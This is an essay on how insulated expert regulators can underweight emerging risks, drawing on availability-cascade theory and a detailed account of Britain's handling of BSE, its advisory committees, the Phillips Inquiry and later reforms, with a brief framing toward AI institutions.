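# When insulated expert regulators underweighted emerging catastrophic risks, and what this means for AI institutions

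## Why risk regulators are insulated, and the two errors they can make

Risk regulation means deciding how much to protect people from hazards such as contaminated food, nuclear accidents and failing banks, and at what cost. Governments hand much of this work to expert agencies, scientific committees and central banks. Many of these bodies are partly insulated from outside pressure. Their members may serve fixed terms, meet in private, or answer to a minister rather than directly to voters. The usual argument for insulation is that public fear is a poor guide to the size of a danger, so a regulator who followed it would spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones.

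Insulated regulators have also underestimated serious risks. In Britain before 1996, expert bodies gave too little weight to the danger that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, would pass to people. Japanese regulators made a similar mistake about the tsunami risk at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, as did financial regulators about the risk of a system-wide collapse before 2008 and several public health bodies about Covid-19 in its first months. Governments now building institutions to judge the dangers of artificial intelligence have to decide whom to insulate their experts from, and consider what else that insulation may keep out.

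### How an availability cascade works

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, make the fullest case for shielding regulators from public alarm in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They begin with the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic often works well enough, but its errors follow a pattern. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-workers told people that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, which make the news, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes, which mostly do not.

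On its own, the availability heuristic would lead individuals to make scattered, private mistakes. Kuran and Sunstein argue that these mistakes become a political force because people get most of their examples from one another. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a perception seems more plausible the more often people voice it in public. It has an informational part and a reputational part.

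In the informational part, people who know little about a hazard infer its size from what others say. Ames announces that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but treats Ames's opinion as evidence and comes to agree. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the claim, but accepts it because two people already do. Douglas sees three believers and asks no further questions. A calculation of a kind common in the economic literature on cascades shows how little evidence such agreement may rest on. Suppose the dump is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each person has a private hunch that is right two times in three. If the first two people both report a hunch of danger, a third whose own hunch is "safe" should still side with them, because the odds of danger given all three hunches are two to one. Everyone afterwards reasons the same way. The agreement of a thousand people then rests on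 two hunches, and when the dump is in fact safe, the first two hunches will both be wrong one time in nine.

Kuran and Sunstein name two conditions for such a process. Most people must lack reliable information of their own, and they must differ in how readily they respond to others, since otherwise everyone would shift at once and there would be no cascade. They add that the resulting consensus can be fragile because it rests on so little information.

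The reputational part concerns what people are willing to say. A resident who doubts the danger may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may exaggerate the danger in case the public later decides it was serious, which Kuran and Sunstein call buying reputational insurance. The two parts reinforce each other because listeners cannot tell which speakers are insincere and so count them all as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiment, in which subjects matched lines by length after confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer. A third of the subjects also answered wrongly, but the share fell below one per cent when a single confederate disagreed with the others.

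Kuran and Sunstein call people who learn to exploit this "availability entrepreneurs", and they include activists, companies and politicians in the group. Their main examples of harmful cascades include the scares over Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples.

There is some evidence that public worry steers policy. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with its own experts' ranking. Sunstein reports that the public's top concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated "high". The public ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution last, though the experts rated them high. The EPA noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's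 list.

A gap between two rankings does not show which one is wrong. Slovic holds that ordinary people have their own kind of rationality and consider more about a risk than the number of deaths. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has made a related objection to Sunstein. Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They write that people may legitimately find one risk less acceptable than another of equal size, as long as they base that judgement on the known facts.

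### The safeguards of 1999

To show what was at stake, Kuran and Sunstein cited an estimate, traceable to an unpublished doctoral thesis, that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost. The estimate covers misdirected spending from all causes, and cascades may account for only part of it. Their remedies were meant to slow a cascade long enough for somebody to check it.

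They wanted Congress to have a risk regulation committee with authority over both statutes and appropriations. It would rank dangers, publicise misallocated spending and initiate legislation to correct it, so that members facing a sudden outcry would have to compare the new danger with existing ones. They also wanted agencies to carry out cost-benefit analysis, which they defended as a commonsense brake and not as the foundation for every decision. They cited a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats, which an analysis indicated would increase deaths because more families would drive instead. Cost-benefit analysis can also speed regulation up, as it did with the removal of lead from petrol.

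Kuran and Sunstein proposed that the executive branch make wider use of peer review, in which informed outsiders examine the evidence behind a regulation. They would also have strengthened the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that has reviewed regulations since 1981. OIRA would gain authority over priorities as well as the balance of costs and benefits, and its experts would investigate doubtful claims while a cascade was still spreading them. A public website, preferably outside government, would give the probability of each hazard at several levels of detail, the simplest of which a schoolchild could understand. It would also show anonymous surveys beside ordinary ones to reveal where people's private opinions differed from their public ones. Courts would strike down rules that a regulator could not plausibly show to do more good than harm. Kuran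 and Sunstein also cautiously defended laws that let producers sue over knowing falsehoods about their goods, but admitted that such laws might frighten people out of reporting real hazards.

*Breaking the Vicious Circle* (Breyer 1995, first published in 1993) had gone further and proposed an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to build one coherent system across separate risk programmes and to move resources from small problems to large ones. Stein's review describes the proposed staff as an elite corps of respected career officials who would balance risks, costs and benefits.

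Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, explains that the circle in Breyer's title consists of public perceptions, congressional politics and technical uncertainty, which together produce gridlock. At Breyer's 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden objected that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did but still feared the reactors more. He thought it "presumptuous and elitist" to assume that they would change their values if someone showed them the calculations. Kuran and Sunstein differed somewhat from Breyer on this point, though they allowed that the difference might be one of emphasis. They thought democratic judgement could properly depart from an expert ranking.

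### What the argument concedes

Kuran and Sunstein saw benefits as well as harms in public alarm. Cascades can overcome apathy and force discussion of problems that have festered for years. Suppose, they write, that global warming is a serious problem but people treat anyone who stresses it as a fanatic. Those who believe in the danger will then hide their belief, and action will be delayed until an activist makes it respectable to speak.

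They also saw that the mechanism can run in reverse. Every availability cascade comes with what they call an unavailability cascade, which gradually removes contrary voices from public discussion. In a footnote they add that the same process can dampen concern about very serious dangers, and that the resulting errors can account for large numbers of premature deaths. The first reports may decide whether public concern grows or fades. If they describe some contamination as minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, alarming evidence gets little circulation, and no outcry follows. The theory therefore applies to neglected dangers as well as to scares, although all three of the paper's main case studies are scares.

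Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield regulators from sudden mass demands "partly to allow them to address significant risks that public opinion is ignoring". An insulated agency that ignores such a risk therefore fails by their standard. But most of the mechanisms they propose, including cost-benefit analysis, peer review and the courts, mainly test action that somebody has already proposed, as they describe them. The congressional committee and OIRA were also supposed to look for neglected dangers, but the article only sketches its reforms and does not say what would oblige either body to act on finding one.

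Kuran and Sunstein make their most awkward concession in note 249, attached to the passage on peer review. Citing the economist Matthew Rabin's survey of psychological research, they write that when outcomes are particularly hard to predict, experts equipped with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who understand how little they know. They also warn that scientists have biases and agendas of their own, and may hide their doubts about a popular claim if their names will become public. They suggest anonymity for timid reviewers but no remedy for overconfident ones, which is a real gap because new dangers are very often hard to predict.

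Sunstein later added that public officials are as prone as anyone else to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic causes complacency as well as fear. Newspaper readers may overestimate the risk of a plane crash because they remember reading about one, while officials may underestimate the risk of a disaster that has no memorable precedent.

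The theory does not limit cascades to crowds. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which spread within one group without affecting neighbouring groups. A committee seems a likely place for one if its members defer to each other's specialities and care about their standing with one another. The result is called groupthink, in which members converge on a shared view because nobody seeks or voices dissent. But people with good information of their own resist cascades better than most, and experts usually have more of it. The risk should therefore be greatest when a committee faces a hazard that none of its members has studied closely.

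### Insulation from whom

Much of the dispute about insulation is muddled because the word covers several arrangements. A body that meets in private and need not respond to petitions is insulated from the public. Secure tenure and an independent budget insulate it from politicians. Limits on industry funding and on officials' later employment insulate it from the firms it oversees. These limits guard against regulatory capture, in which interest, dependence or a shared outlook leads a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. A body that chooses its advisers from a small circle or keeps its data to itself is insulated from outside experts, whether or not anyone intended it.

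Regulators can be insulated from voters without being insulated from industry. Lofstedt (2018) quotes admiring accounts of an older European style of regulation. According to one, European technical agencies were "better insulated against the winds of electoral politics" than American ones because career civil servants staffed them. According to another, from 1981, the rules enforced by Britain's alkali inspectors, who policed air pollution from chemical works, could easily have become an intolerable nuisance to industry without intelligent and helpful administration. Distance from voters evidently went together with a considerate attitude to the factories.

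Kuran and Sunstein's plan would have protected agencies from public outcry but exposed them to other influences. Peer review would have opened them to outside scientists, a stronger OIRA would have brought them closer to the president, and court review would have given aggrieved companies another way to fight a rule. So a failure by a body that shut out independent scientists, or relied on industry for its information, is only weak evidence against their plan, though it is stronger evidence against the looser idea that experts do best when left alone.

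### How warnings weaken on the way

A warning can also fail without anybody deciding to reject it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, sought to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes provoke strong public concern. In their framework, a signal about a hazard passes through "stations", each of which may strengthen or weaken it. These include the news media, cultural groups, personal networks and the scientist who communicates the risk assessment. The change can happen while the information travels or later, in the way society responds. Kasperson and Kasperson (1996), in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, gave examples of both strengthening and weakening, and argued that the way institutions process a risk greatly shapes how risk managers respond.

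Risk attenuation is the weakening of a warning as it passes through people and institutions. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose a laboratory reports that a food additive has harmed some test animals, that the cause is unclear, and that nobody has yet looked for the effect in people. The secretary of an advisory committee shortens this to "no evidence of harm to humans", which is true. A press office then shortens it to "safe", which is not what the laboratory found. Each summary is reasonable given the text it was based on, but the minister who reads the last one believes that scientists have tested the additive on people and cleared it.

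Insulation affects how many ways a warning can reach a decision-maker. If bad news can arrive only through one office, the decision-maker won't learn what that office leaves out. A newspaper, an opposition politician or a rival laboratory may supply the missing information, but these routes also carry false rumours, which were Kuran and Sunstein's concern.

### Missed threats, false alarms and the price of a precaution

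A regulator can make two opposite errors. A missed threat is a real danger that it dismisses or acts on too late. A false alarm is a feared danger that proves absent or minor. With the same information, a regulator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weaker evidence, it will catch more real dangers but also respond to more imaginary ones. Better information can reduce both errors. Much of the disagreement over insulation is about whether it can also reduce both or only trades one for the other. Its defenders expect it to improve judgement by giving experts time to sort good evidence from bad. But if in practice it only raises the amount of evidence a regulator demands before acting, it will reduce false alarms and increase missed threats.

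One response is to demand caution whenever there is doubt. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this as a general rule on the ground that every course, inaction included, creates some risk, so that a strict ban on risky steps would forbid them all. He does accept that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, and he cites a collection of cases in which governments reacted too slowly, to asbestos and sulphur dioxide among other things. A simple expected-value rule covers both points. A precaution pays when

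p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of that loss which the precaution would prevent, and C is what the precaution costs. The break-even probability is C divided by L × s. If a measure costs £10 million and would prevent half of a £5 billion loss, it pays at any probability above 0.4 per cent. If the loss would be £500 billion, the threshold drops to 0.004 per cent.

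With numbers like these, an expert who calls a disaster "unlikely" has not helped a regulator decide whether to guard against it. An annual chance of one in a thousand adds up to nearly four per cent over forty years. Delay also tends to shrink s. If the danger is one that spreads, a measure that would prevent half the harm this month may prevent a tenth of it next year. C has to include any new dangers that the precaution creates, such as the road deaths from the child-seat proposal. The rule also treats a large loss at a small probability as no worse than a small loss at a large one if the expected loss is the same, so someone who wants extra protection against ruin will act below the break-even point. A regulator who has no idea what p is can use the rule only to work out how low p would have to be for doing nothing to be the better choice.

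A regulator underweights a risk when it gives the risk less weight than the evidence available at the time warranted, whatever happened later. A danger with a one-in-a-hundred chance sometimes happens, and a regulator who declined an expensive precaution against it may still have decided well. Showing underweighting in the case of BSE, Fukushima, the banks or Covid-19 therefore requires establishing what evidence existed, who had it and when, and comparing it with the decisions made and the precautions available at that time.

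Whether insulation is to blame depends mostly on who had the evidence. If outside scientists had it and the regulator did not consult them, insulation from outside experts may well have caused the failure. If the evidence was in the regulator's own files but never reached the decision-makers, the failure was internal, and more public pressure might or might not have brought the evidence to light. If the decision-makers had the evidence, understood it and still waited, industry or ministers may have influenced them, in which case the regulator was not insulated enough from those groups. If nobody had the evidence, the regulator did not underweight the risk.

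## BSE in Britain, 1986 to 1996

In November 1986 the British agriculture ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified a new brain disease in cattle. Sick cows became nervous, lost their balance and died, and their brains had tiny holes like those seen in scrapie, a long-known disease of sheep. The laboratory's scientists named the disease bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE. It belongs to a small family of infections, the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies (TSEs), which also includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal dementia in people.

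Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist writing in the London Review of Books, describes the majority view of how these diseases work. Animal cells carry a normally harmless protein called the prion protein. When an abnormal, misfolded version touches a normal molecule, it makes that molecule misfold too, and the newly misfolded molecule then makes others misfold. The abnormal protein builds up over years or decades until brain cells die. It also survives heat, radiation and months of soaking in formaldehyde.

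BSE became an epidemic because the infection survived when renderers cooked slaughterhouse waste into meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to cattle as a protein supplement. A cow that ate contaminated meal typically showed no symptoms for about five years. If the farmer sent it to slaughter before then, its remains went back into feed and infected other cattle. BSE could therefore spread through several rounds of infection before vets saw enough sick animals to notice the disease, and most infected cattle looked healthy when they were slaughtered for meat.

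### The first eighteen months

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) first restricted what its staff could say. The head of pathology at the ministry's laboratory marked his first minute on the disease "Confidential" in December 1986. In 1987 a government vet wrote a letter about BSE for the *Veterinary Record*, but his superior stopped it, citing "possible effects on exports and the political implications". Pennington also quotes an instruction that field staff must not discuss the disease with research institutes or universities, although several of Britain's leading scrapie researchers worked in such institutes. The first scientific description appeared only at the end of October 1987, and MAFF did not consult the Department of Health until March 1988.

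The ministry's own research went faster. John Wilesmith, its epidemiologist, had traced the disease to meat and bone meal by the end of 1987. Ministers banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, they told Parliament they had done so before receiving any outside advice. The ban was the most important single measure against the epidemic, and it came within two years of the first diagnosis.

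The feed ban also failed to keep all cattle remains out of cattle feed. The ministry gave the feed trade about five weeks' notice, which allowed merchants to sell existing stocks. Mills could still put cattle remains into pig and poultry feed, often on the same machinery they used for cattle feed. Officials assumed that a trace of contamination would not matter, but by 1994 an experiment had shown that one gram of infected brain could give a calf the disease. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban eventually developed BSE.

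### The Southwood Working Party

In spring 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists to advise it on BSE, including any danger to people. Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the group. The other members were the virologist Anthony Epstein, the neurologist John Walton and William Martin, a retired veterinary scientist. None of them was a TSE specialist. Southwood later explained that they had agreed to avoid anyone involved in the dispute over what the infectious agent was.

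The reason was respectable, since a panel of rivals might have spent its meetings arguing about proteins and viruses. But the government needed to know how easily such infections pass between species and how small a dose can cause one, and specialists had studied these questions for years. Pennington thinks that leaving out Alan Dickinson, whose group in Edinburgh had done much of the basic work on scrapie in mice, almost certainly prolonged people's exposure to BSE. That is a strong claim, because Dickinson might not have persuaded the others, but a member with his knowledge would at least have pressed them on the weak points in their reasoning.

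The working party had no direct evidence about people, so it reasoned by analogy with scrapie. It thought cattle had probably caught BSE from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie. The British had eaten sheep with scrapie for at least two hundred years, and detailed studies had found no link with CJD, so the working party concluded that BSE would probably be harmless to people too.

Nobody had tested the first step, that BSE came from scrapie. According to Pennington, the experiment of feeding scrapie-infected material to cows did not begin until 1997. Even if that step had been right, the conclusion would have been doubtful, because researchers already knew that passing through a new species could change which animals a strain of scrapie could infect. BSE would have just made such a crossing, since scrapie was not known to infect cattle naturally. Lord Phillips's inquiry, which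 the government set up in 1998, thought that BSE had more likely begun with a chance mutation in a cow or another animal in the 1970s.

The working party reported to ministers on 9 February 1989. It judged that the risk of transmission to people "appeared remote" and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It also complained of the "paucity of the available evidence" and warned that, if these judgements were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It expected cattle to be a dead end for the infection and forecast between 17,000 and 20,000 cases in all. The number of cases passed 20,000 within two years.

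At its first meeting, in June 1988, the Southwood Working Party advised the government to destroy cattle with symptoms, which kept the sickest animals out of food. For infected animals that still looked healthy, it proposed only that makers of baby food leave out certain organs. The Phillips inquiry criticised this distinction between infants and everyone else. If the risk justified protecting infants from cattle brain, a similar precaution for the rest of the population would have cost little.

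Southwood later revealed that the wording was also meant to avoid a vaccine scare. Manufacturers used cattle serum in some vaccines, and injection transmits TSE much more effectively than eating does. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reports his admission to the inquiry that the working party had played this danger down. Its members feared that a stronger warning would frighten parents away from vaccination and so cause deaths. Large numbers of British parents had abandoned the whooping cough vaccine after a scare in the 1970s. Southwood was still worried after the report came out. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* reports that he wrote privately to the virologist David Tyrrell in July 1989 that he had the danger from injections "very much in mind". Some manufacturers kept using the serum until 1991.

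The fear about vaccination was reasonable. The working party could have told the medicines regulators everything and the public somewhat less, and to some extent it did so by alerting the licensing authorities. But readers who took "remote" as a plain scientific estimate did not know that the working party had also chosen the word to prevent alarm. Farmers Weekly also reports a claim that the Department of Health had not told the pharmaceutical industry about the scientists' concerns.

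Southwood also said in evidence that, before the working party began work, MAFF's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, told him he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported that Andrews disputed this and said no record supported it. If Andrews did express this hope, it did not stop the working party from soon recommending the destruction of sick cattle, for which the government had to compensate farmers.

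### How the warning dropped out

Parliamentary records show that MAFF dropped the judgement's qualifications within weeks. Hansard for 16 February 1989, a week after ministers received the report, records MAFF's answer that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". This was true but uninformative, because infected people would have shown no symptoms for years and nobody had yet looked for them.

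When ministers published the report, they presented its conclusion as a simple inference, saying that the risk appeared remote and it was "therefore most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health (Hansard, 10 March 1989). On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the hazard from cattle that were incubating the disease but did not yet look ill. He was right to ask, because the slaughter policy did not cover those animals. The junior agriculture minister, Donald Thompson, replied in one sentence that Southwood had found implications for human health most unlikely (Hansard, 4 April 1989). Thompson did not mention the thin evidence or the warning about what would follow if the judgement was wrong.

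Phillips found that until 1996 people kept citing the report as if it had established a scientific certainty and not a "provisional opinion". Ministers, chief medical officers and the meat trade all repeated that beef was safe, and the public could easily have taken them for several independent authorities. But they were mostly relying on the same four men, who had written that they had little evidence. This resembles the informational half of Kuran and Sunstein's cascade, except that it spread reassurance and began with officials.

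Officials outside London had trouble getting their doubts heard. Deirdre Hine, who became chief medical officer for Wales in 1990, and her colleagues objected to categorical statements that beef was safe. A medical officer at the Department of Health replied that he was surprised they put so much effort into challenging people who were more senior and had "frequent access to the real experts". In Scotland, the civil servant who received the main advisory committee's papers found them "all Greek" and filed them, and they never reached the chief medical officer. The head of veterinary research in Northern Ireland doubted that BSE was scrapie in cattle, and said so at European Commission meetings. Pennington, who tells all three stories, thinks officials in London left a good deal of expertise in the rest of the United Kingdom unused.

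### The offal ban and the infected cat

Ministers went further than Southwood on one point. In June 1989 John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, announced a ban on using certain cattle organs in any human food. From November the ban covered the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old. These were the tissues most likely to carry infection, so the ban protected people from animals that were infected but looked healthy. It probably saved more lives than any other decision about food in these years.

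The government played down the ban. In Hansard for 13 June 1989, MacGregor says again that the working party regarded the risk as remote, and speaks of "extreme prudence". Phillips concluded that this kind of presentation had hidden the ban's importance for public health. Slaughterhouse workers and local inspectors had the tedious job of removing the whole spinal cord from every carcass, while the government told them that the danger was barely worth considering.

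In May 1990 vets diagnosed a spongiform encephalopathy in a pet cat, the first time anyone had seen such a disease in cats. Cats had presumably had as much chance as people to eat scrapie-infected sheep, so BSE now seemed able to infect animals that scrapie did not. This weakened the analogy with scrapie on which official confidence rested. The case did not prove that people were in danger, but it was a reason to reassess whether the risk to them was "remote".

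Ministers responded mainly with reassurance. John Gummer, MacGregor's successor, tried to feed a hamburger to his young daughter in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer for England, Sir Donald Acheson, declared beef safe for everyone. But the government also funded a national unit in Edinburgh to look for changes in CJD, on the advice of a research committee under Tyrrell. It made that committee a standing body, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which did include TSE specialists. In September 1990, after researchers had infected a pig with BSE in an experiment, ministers banned the same offal from all animal feed.

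Outside government, the microbiologist Richard Lacey and his colleague Stephen Dealler argued that a disease which had crossed one species barrier might well cross another. Lacey went to the newspapers because he thought official channels were useless. He warned that in the worst case Britain could lose a generation of people, and he wanted the government to slaughter every affected herd. A House of Commons committee attacked his evidence in 1990. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, he was an availability entrepreneur. The Phillips inquiry found some of his and Dealler's conclusions speculative, extreme or wrong, but many of them vindicated. It also decided that the public concern Lacey aroused had, with hindsight, been beneficial. Although he was an unreliable messenger, the alarm he raised partly made up for a well-connected committee's failure to do its job.

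Small decisions could take years. In November 1989 somebody pointed out that schoolchildren dissected cows' eyeballs, which are extensions of the brain. Scottish education officials advised against the practice three months later. Officials in England argued that it would be inconsistent to stop children dissecting eyes when people could still legally eat them, since eyes were not on the list of banned offal. The guidance came out in December 1992, after three drafts and a round of consultation. The number of children at risk was probably very small, but telling schools to use something else would have taken little effort.

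### From "safe to eat" to the announcement

In April 1995 the new national Meat Hygiene Service took over slaughterhouse inspection from local councils. That year inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat. Some processors also stripped the last scraps of meat from backbones by machine, which could carry spinal cord into cheap burgers and pies. SEAC advised the government to stop this practice, and ministers did so in December.

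On 7 December, ministers and MAFF officials decided to use SEAC "to try to get the message across that beef was safe" (the inquiry's words, quoted in The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, 2000). At their invitation, SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, wrote to a newspaper that the committee had a "high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. His letter became the basis of a press conference a week later. The journal's editors agreed with Phillips that SEAC existed to advise the government and should not have appeared to support the beef market.

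The Edinburgh unit had meanwhile noticed several cases of an unusual CJD in young people, with a different pattern of brain damage. The illness, now called variant CJD (vCJD), often began with depression or anxiety, and patients then lost their balance, their memory and finally their speech. On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament of ten such patients. SEAC had advised him that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. The same day, the chief medical officer recorded a message saying he would keep eating beef. Beef sales collapsed, and the European Union banned British beef exports within a week.

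### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The government asked the BSE Inquiry to judge the response to BSE up to 20 March 1996 "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time" (BSE Inquiry, 2000). The inquiry's three members were Lord Phillips, a judge, June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist. They published sixteen volumes in October 2000.

The BSE Inquiry did not find that the government had lied. It found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote, and it credited most of those responsible for the response. The main measures were sensible, but some came late, and officials did not think hard enough about how to carry them out. Because officials believed that BSE did not threaten people, they were less rigorous about the measures meant to protect the public. They took precautions without telling the public, or the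 people who had to enforce the rules, that BSE might endanger people.

The inquiry said the object of the whole approach had been "sedation". Officials feared the public would overreact, so they expressed more certainty than they had. After the 1996 announcement, people concluded that the government had deliberately misled them. Officials sincerely believed their reassurances, but these damaged public trust about as much as lies would have.

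Scientific training gave little protection against these errors. By Pennington's count, the inquiry attributed 18 mistakes to doctors, 15 to vets, 5 to other scientists, 17 to other civil servants and 4 to ministers. These totals partly reflect who did most of the work on BSE, so they don't show that experts were more prone to error, but they do make it hard to blame the affair on politicians overruling their advisers.

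Phillips concluded that expert committees should cover the fields in which the government is likely to need advice, which Southwood's group had not done. He also found that MAFF and the Department of Health had virtually delegated policy to SEAC. Kerr (1998), in *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will*, presents much the same fact as an achievement, stating that successive governments had accepted and acted upon all of SEAC's advice. Delegating policy in this way left scientists to decide how much risk the public should bear and how much the industry should pay, which is a political choice. It also allowed ministers to wait for a committee when they already knew enough to act.

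### The ministry's two jobs

MAFF had a dual mandate. It supported farmers and the food trade, and it also shared responsibility for the safety of what they sold. Southwood came to think that this had mattered, and wrote in *Too secret...too late* that MAFF had been too optimistic and "too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry". He thought the results were secrecy, a late start, an anxiety to keep research in-house and an over-optimistic reading of scientific advice.

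Phillips disagreed in part. He found that MAFF had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers, and some of the evidence supports him. The feed ban hurt renderers, and the offal ban went beyond what the independent scientists had asked for. But a dual mandate can influence officials even without such a policy. The official who suppressed the 1987 letter was thinking first about exports, as someone in his post would, whereas in a health ministry he might have thought first about whom to warn.

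Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who study science policy, go further and argue that MAFF's policy came first and shaped the advice that later seemed to justify it. In their account, the ministry wanted to avoid public spending and protect the beef market. It chose or helped to choose the advisers, framed their questions, and controlled most of the data and diseased tissue that outsiders would have needed to reach a different view. The advisers then adjusted their recommendations to what they thought the ministry would accept. Southwood said in 1996 that the group had regarded a broad ban on cattle offal as a "no-goer". Ministers presented the resulting advice as the verdict of independent science, which concealed the political choices in it.

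The argument is persuasive about the precautions that the working party left out. Southwood's remark, and his evidence about Andrews if one accepts it, suggest that he was anticipating what MAFF would tolerate. The argument is less persuasive about the risk estimate. The analogy with scrapie also convinced many scientists who were independent of MAFF, and SEAC remained fairly confident after specialists had joined it. An honest scientist in 1989 could have thought the risk low, but there was much less reason to conclude that little needed to be done about infected cattle that looked healthy.

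There is little direct evidence that a scare about eggs changed any decision about BSE, though some people have suggested that it made officials more afraid of alarming the public. In December 1988 Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, said that salmonella affected most British egg production. Sales dropped sharply, the industry was furious, and she resigned within two weeks. Salmonella in eggs was a growing problem, but she overstated it. The working party was finishing its report that winter, and it would be surprising if nobody in MAFF drew a lesson from the affair. However, the restrictions on information had begun two years earlier, and the fear for vaccination, which Southwood admitted, is much better documented than any effect of the egg scare.

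### The toll and the forecasts

Britain confirmed more than 180,000 cases of BSE in cattle, over 95 per cent of the world total, according to IFST (2019), the food scientists' professional body. Many more infected cattle went undetected, and Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that people had eaten more than 700,000 of them. The government slaughtered over four million cattle as a precaution, and the crisis had cost public funds about £4 billion by the early 2000s. Most of that money was spent after March 1996, when ministers were trying to revive the market even though buyers no longer believed them.

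By 10 February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had recorded 178 deaths from vCJD in the United Kingdom, 123 of them confirmed by post-mortem evidence. No known patient was still alive. A few people caught the infection from donated blood. The unit's annual report also describes a patient, identified in 2010, who had signs of infection in the spleen but no symptoms, and who was probably infected through blood products for haemophilia.

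Researchers had feared a far larger number. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with a final total between 63 and 136,000. The range was wide because nobody knew the incubation period. The few cases already seen could have been most of the epidemic if the period was short, or only the beginning if it was several decades. Each year without a steep rise ruled out more of the worst possibilities, and by 2001 Alain-Jacques Valleron and colleagues expected about 205 cases in total.

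A little uncertainty remains. Almost all patients have had one genetic variant of the prion protein, which about 40 per cent of the British population carries, and people without it may take longer to fall ill. In 2013 Noel Gill and colleagues found abnormal prion protein in 16 of about 32,000 stored appendixes, roughly one in 2,000. If the people they came from were silently infected, most will probably never develop symptoms, because exposure peaked three decades ago.

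Whether officials underweighted the risk depends on the evidence available at the time, so the low toll does not show that they were right to call the risk remote. If, in 2000, well-informed modellers with dozens of cases to study could not rule out 100,000 deaths, four scientists without any cases had no basis for ruling them out in 1989. The offal ban accounts for part of the low toll. People's strong natural resistance probably accounts for more, and nobody had measured that when ministers were giving their assurances.

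The word "remote" was too vague to guide a decision, as the break-even rule shows with some invented numbers. Suppose that enforcing the offal ban properly would have cost £30 million, that the feared outcome was 5,000 deaths, that the government valued each life at £1 million, and that enforcement would have prevented 60 per cent of the deaths. The avoidable loss is then £3 billion, so enforcement is worth its cost if the chance of that outcome is above one per cent. A scientist might use "remote" for one chance in fifty, which would justify enforcement, or for one in a million, which would not.

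The estimate that transmission was unlikely is therefore the weakest evidence of underweighting. The failure to revise it after the infected cat was found is stronger evidence, and the strongest is the handling of cheap precautions, which officials adopted but then enforced as if they hardly mattered. The same evidence would not have justified everything Lacey wanted. Slaughtering every affected herd in 1990 would have been enormously expensive and, judging by what researchers now know, would have saved far fewer lives than he feared would be lost.

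### The Food Standards Agency and open committees

According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks to people and be open about those risks. By then a new government had begun to take food safety away from MAFF. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000 with the protection of public health as its main purpose. Its board meets in public, and the agency may publish its advice to ministers. In 2001 the government merged MAFF into a new department for the environment and rural affairs.

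SEAC also opened its meetings to the public, and the government issued a code of practice telling scientific committees to publish their papers and state what they were unsure of. Outsiders could then compare a committee's reasoning with a minister's summary of it, which would have made the one-sentence answer of April 1989 harder to give. The government closed SEAC in 2011, after the epidemic had faded, and moved its work to another committee.

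The early results were mixed. The Lancet complained in November 2000 that the FSA had quietly lifted part of the ban on calves' offal the month before, apparently to help the beef industry. Its editors also wanted the chief medical officer to become independent of the government, which has not happened. The FSA did better with the rule that kept older cattle out of food. It reviewed the evidence openly and advised ministers that testing could replace the rule. Ministers made the change in 2005 without a public outcry.

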